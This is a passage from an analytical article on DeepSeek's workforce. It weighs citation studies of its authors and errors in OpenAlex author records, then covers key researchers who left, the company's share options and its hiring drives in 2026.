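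Of the 201 people with known affiliations, 111 had listed only Chinese institutions, 86 had listed both Chinese and foreign ones, and four had no Chinese affiliation. Forty-nine had a link to the United States at some point, 31 of them for a single year. In June 2026 the same two researchers added DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 papers in the Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, which increased the pool to 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had listed only Chinese institutions. That was 53.5%, down slightly from 55.2% a year earlier.

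These pools included people who were not researchers. Of the 197 people on the V3 paper, 30 annotated data and 17 worked in business and compliance. Statistics for the whole pool are therefore limited evidence about the people who designed the models.

### Universities

*DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (Allen, 2025) reports a smaller check, done by hand. Allen, a scholar of Chinese higher education, looked up the core contributors to several DeepSeek papers and the people those papers marked as having left. There were 31 of them, coincidentally the same number as in the Hoover studies' key team, though the two groups were different. He found degrees for 22 of the 31 on personal sites, LinkedIn and similar pages.

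| University | Authors affiliated directly (Zegart and Johnston) | Undergraduate degrees (Allen) | Graduate degrees (Allen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking | 20 | 4 | 9 |
| Tsinghua | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| Nanjing | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sun Yat-sen | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Zhejiang | 10 or fewer | 1 | 1 |

The figure for Zhejiang is an inference. Zegart and Johnston name Nanjing and Sun Yat-sen as the universities with the most authors after Tsinghua, so Zhejiang presumably had no more than either university. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had 18 direct affiliations, or 53 including its institutes.

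Peking University ranks first in both sources. Tsinghua is also prominent, mainly through its graduate school. Zhejiang, Liang's own university, does not stand out from several other good universities. In June 2026 Cui Tianyi, a DeepSeek team leader and Zhejiang graduate, said a rumour that the company accepted only Tsinghua, Peking and Zhejiang degrees was "false", according to Chinesepress's *DeepSeek开启大规模招聘* (2026). Allen found several degrees from less famous places, such as Heilongjiang Institute of Engineering, which supports Cui's denial.

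Allen also checked Liang's statement that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. He looked up the degrees of the core contributors to R1, DeepSeek's January 2025 reasoning model, and all the ones he could find were earned in China. Two people had foreign doctorates, one from Monash University in Australia and one from the University of Texas at Austin. He found both through a paper on a vision model that came out after Liang's interview, so Liang may well have been right about V2.

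### "Not so green after all"

Zegart and Johnston disputed the popular story that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced people. Based on citation records, they wrote that its researchers were "not so green after all". The median author in the whole pool had 249 citations, and the median member of the key team had 501. The key team's median h-index was 10, meaning that a typical member had written 10 papers with at least 10 citations each.

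For comparison, they looked up the 265 people credited on the system card for OpenAI's o1 model, who had a median of 338 citations. DeepSeek's key team had a much higher median, but it includes only people who worked on every paper, while the OpenAI figure covers everyone on the list. When the full lists are compared, DeepSeek's median is lower for citations (249 to 338) and slightly higher for h-index (7 to 6).

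Citations are also a poor measure of the experience Liang meant, because a doctoral student in AI can publish a great deal without ever having had a job. Guo Daya, a lead researcher on R1, is an example. In 2020, while still a student, Guo was joint first author of CodeBERT, an early language model for programming code and ordinary text. Guo finished a doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University in 2023, according to AI Productivity's *DeepSeek-R1 Lead Author Daya Guo Has Reportedly Left the Company*, and was on DeepSeek's first model paper by January 2024. A bibliometric study will count someone like this as established, even though Liang could truthfully call them a new graduate.

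Some of the citations are to DeepSeek's own papers. When Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, R1 was already famous and everyone in the key team had co-written at least five DeepSeek papers. The effect of these papers is more obvious in the Hoover Institution update, where the median citation count for the whole pool rises from 249 to 681. The update attributes part of the increase to the attention DeepSeek's 2025 work received. Because success at DeepSeek raised these researchers' citation counts, the later figure can't show how experienced they were when Liang hired them.

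### People with the same name

OpenAlex also has to work out which papers belong to which of several people with the same name, and it can mistakenly combine different people's papers in one record. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, compared OpenAlex's records for 900 scholars in China with separately assembled publication lists, and did the same for the United States and Europe. They judged its precision, the share of papers in a person's record that belong to that person, to be "not high" in any of the regions. Under the name Zhiguo Zhang, they found three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people. Their sample leaned towards scholars who were hard to tell apart, so OpenAlex may be more accurate on average. But DeepSeek's authors mostly have Chinese names, and many people share the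 same spellings in the Latin alphabet.

Several of the careers in Zegart and Johnston look like mergers of this kind:

- Liang appears as someone who moved back and forth between China and the United States. His known biography has no American period.
- Zhenda Xie, a member of the key team, appears with eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an American optics society. Allen found that Xie studied entirely in China and had been an intern at Microsoft Research Asia.
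- Guo Daya appears in Britain and at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. Tech Buzz China's *GUO Daya (郭达雅)* (2026) lists two degrees from Sun Yat-sen, with the doctorate run jointly with Microsoft Research Asia. OpenAlex may have filed that laboratory under Microsoft's British one, but this wouldn't explain Rensselaer.
- Bingxuan Wang appears as someone who went to the United States and stayed, although Wang worked on all five DeepSeek papers and then took a job at Tencent.

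The study's list of American institutions also includes Pfizer, Amgen, a cancer centre and a children's hospital. A few of DeepSeek's staff may have come from medicine, but this many medical employers is strange for an AI company. Zegart and Johnston explained how they dealt with missing profiles, but not how they checked for profiles that combined different people's records.

Merging two people's records adds foreign institutions and citations, so the true proportion of DeepSeek authors with purely Chinese careers is probably higher than the study's 55%, and the authors' true citation counts are probably lower. Merging may also help explain why authors with American links were the most cited, since merged records tend to have both more citations and more countries. OpenAlex also splits some people's work across several records, which could hide years abroad. Of Zhao and Chen's 900 Chinese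 scholars, 87 had more than one record. But for the people whose careers can be checked, the errors tend to overstate foreign experience.

The Hoover studies are good evidence that China trained most of DeepSeek's staff, but weak evidence that the staff were experienced. They contain little information on whether staff had held jobs before, which was the subject of Liang's claim.

### Who left

Four members of the key team had taken jobs elsewhere by April 2026. Feng's article *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026) gives their start dates. Luo Fuli joined the phone maker Xiaomi in November 2025 to run its MiMo AI laboratory. Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first model, went to Tencent's Hunyuan team at the end of that year. Ruan Chong became chief scientist of DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company, in January 2026, and Guo Daya joined ByteDance's Seed laboratory in April as one of the leaders of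 its work on agents. They may have left DeepSeek earlier than these dates. *DeepSeek Before V4* puts Ruan's exit in "early 2025", but this may be a slip, because it lists him among people who left between late 2025 and early 2026. It also names a fifth person who left, Wei Haoran, a core author of DeepSeek's text-recognition models who was not part of the key team.

DeepSeek has lost four of the 31 people on its key team (13%), including the lead researcher on R1, a serious loss for a company whose founder calls the team its moat. But the V4 paper, published the same month Guo joined ByteDance, lists only ten former employees among nearly 300 contributors (about 3%), according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*. Feng used DeepSeek's contributor lists to argue that turnover among core researchers was fairly low.

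Author lists can make turnover look lower than it is, because someone who worked on a paper can leave months before it comes out and still be credited. The bibliography of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI interpretability, reproduces much of the V4 author list, including Wang, Ruan and Guo. Anyone who left before working on V4 would not be listed, and so would not count among the ten. Luo seems to be such a case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) orders its authors by first name, and Fuli Luo does not appear where that order would put the name. Absence doesn't prove that someone has left, though, because a person who moved to another project would also be missing.

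This is hard to reconcile with the Hoover Institution update, which reported that the key team on all seven papers still had 31 members. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so the total could have stayed at 31 only if nobody had dropped out, and Luo apparently had. The update also gives the team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, compared with 501 in the first study. The update used a stricter rule for including authors, and the researchers may have recalculated the old team as well. Either way, the unchanged total of 31 is not evidence that DeepSeek kept its people.

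Liang had said that DeepSeek might train top people itself, and the leavers' new jobs give his view some support. Within about three years of DeepSeek's founding, other companies were hiring its researchers to lead laboratories and teams. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, relayed a LatePost report that Guo's total pay could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options. Yicai Global (2026) reported that a vice-president at Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese business, denied rumours of a salary near that figure and said Guo had the laboratory's standard package of cash and options vesting over four years. The vice-president gave no total, so the package could still be very large if the options do well.

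### Share options and a stable team

Before the first funding round of June 2026, DeepSeek had no outside investors and its shares had no market price, so it had little to offer against such packages. According to Feng, it now has an option plan and has given substantial amounts to important and long-serving staff. After the second round, the company had a few hundred people and was valued at more than 500 billion yuan. It reportedly hopes to list in Shanghai as early as 2027, which would let staff sell their shares. The option plan is hard to check from outside because DeepSeek's public ownership records show no separate vehicle for employees' shares.

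Feng also wrote that Liang's remark to investors about keeping the team stable had worked as a request not to poach. Investors who wanted a place in the funding round had good reason not to encourage DeepSeek's researchers to start their own companies, and those who got in now have a stake in keeping the team together. Hardly any former DeepSeek staff have founded startups, in a year when many senior people left other Chinese AI companies to do so. Feng attributed this partly to DeepSeek's flat structure, which produces few managers known outside the company.

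There have been few reports of core staff leaving since the first round. It is too early to credit the options with this, because only about five months had passed when Feng wrote and a quiet departure might not make the news. The plan rewards people for time spent at DeepSeek, so Liang is now paying a good deal to keep the experience his staff have built up there, even if he thinks little of experience gained elsewhere.

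### The recruitment drives of 2026

Cui was the most experienced of the year's known technical recruits. Chow (2026) reported in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* that Cui joined in March after nearly nine years at Jane Street, an American quantitative trading firm, and four at a Hong Kong trading firm that Cui co-founded. Cui leads the team building DeepSeek's "harness", the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, for example by writing and running code. Cui had about 13 years' experience, well over the eight-year limit that a headhunter described to 36Kr.

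On June 25, DeepSeek announced that it planned to at least double the size of every department and advertised 33 kinds of post. The notice sounded very much like Liang. Xu (2026), in *DeepSeek on hiring spree*, quoted it as saying that the company's philosophy was to give newcomers "the most core and important tasks" and that it "never sought geniuses". "Newcomers" could mean people new to the company as well as those new to work, but Chinesepress noted that every post was open to interns. The openings included deep-learning researchers and a "Frontier" post on continual learning and self-improving models, according to the Beijing News's *DeepSeek发布招聘信息* (2026). DeepSeek was also looking for lawyers, accountants, personnel staff and people to run data centres.

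In September, by contrast, Cui advertised about 150 posts for engineers with two to ten years' experience, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers* (2026) and Tao's *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* (2026). The two-year minimum excluded new graduates, and none of the posts was in research. Some of the engineers would work on the servers behind DeepSeek's online services and research tools, and others on the computing systems in which agents run. Tao cited a Chinese report that DeepSeek's headcount had passed 300 by the release of V4. *DeepSeek Before V4* had put it at about 200 that spring, possibly counting fewer kinds of staff. On either figure, 150 is a very large addition.

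DeepSeek kept hiring through the autumn. In late September it filled its long-vacant post of chief financial officer with Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. In October it merged the harness, web, app and platform teams into one product department and began looking urgently for designers and product managers, including senior ones, according to Feng. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) reported that month that the company was still expanding rapidly. The latest advertisements are again open to beginners. TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (2026) reported on December 1 that two new agent teams in Hangzhou and Beijing wanted interns as well as full-time staff.

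### Has Liang changed his mind?

The September posts fit Liang's original argument better than they first appear to. In 2023 he had allowed that experience suits short-term goals. Keeping a busy online service running is an immediate problem, and other companies have already found many of the answers. TMTPost's *大扩军之后，DeepSeek怎么走* (2026) pointed out that users were still meeting "server busy" messages and broken conversations around the time of V4's release. An engineer who has dealt with such failures before is likely to fix them sooner than a gifted graduate who has not. Cui gave a similar reason for the hiring drive, writing that everything in computing becomes far more complex as it grows, from the number of users to the number of machines.

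Another reason is practical. Beginners need people to learn from, and a company trying to double in size has fewer of them for each new recruit.

It is less clear how Cui's own appointment fits Liang's case against experience. Agents are central to DeepSeek's long-term plans, so by Liang's reasoning the harness team was a natural job for someone with fresh ideas. Cui had experience, but it was in trading, and Cui was something of a newcomer to building agents. High-Flyer had done the reverse when it hired AI specialists who knew nothing about markets. Liang has also always said that he doesn't avoid experienced people.

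The eight-year limit clearly no longer applies to engineers, if it ever did. It may still apply to researchers, since the June notice offered research posts to interns and the September drive for experienced staff included no research posts. But these are advertisements, and DeepSeek hasn't said how many of the researchers it has since hired came straight from university.
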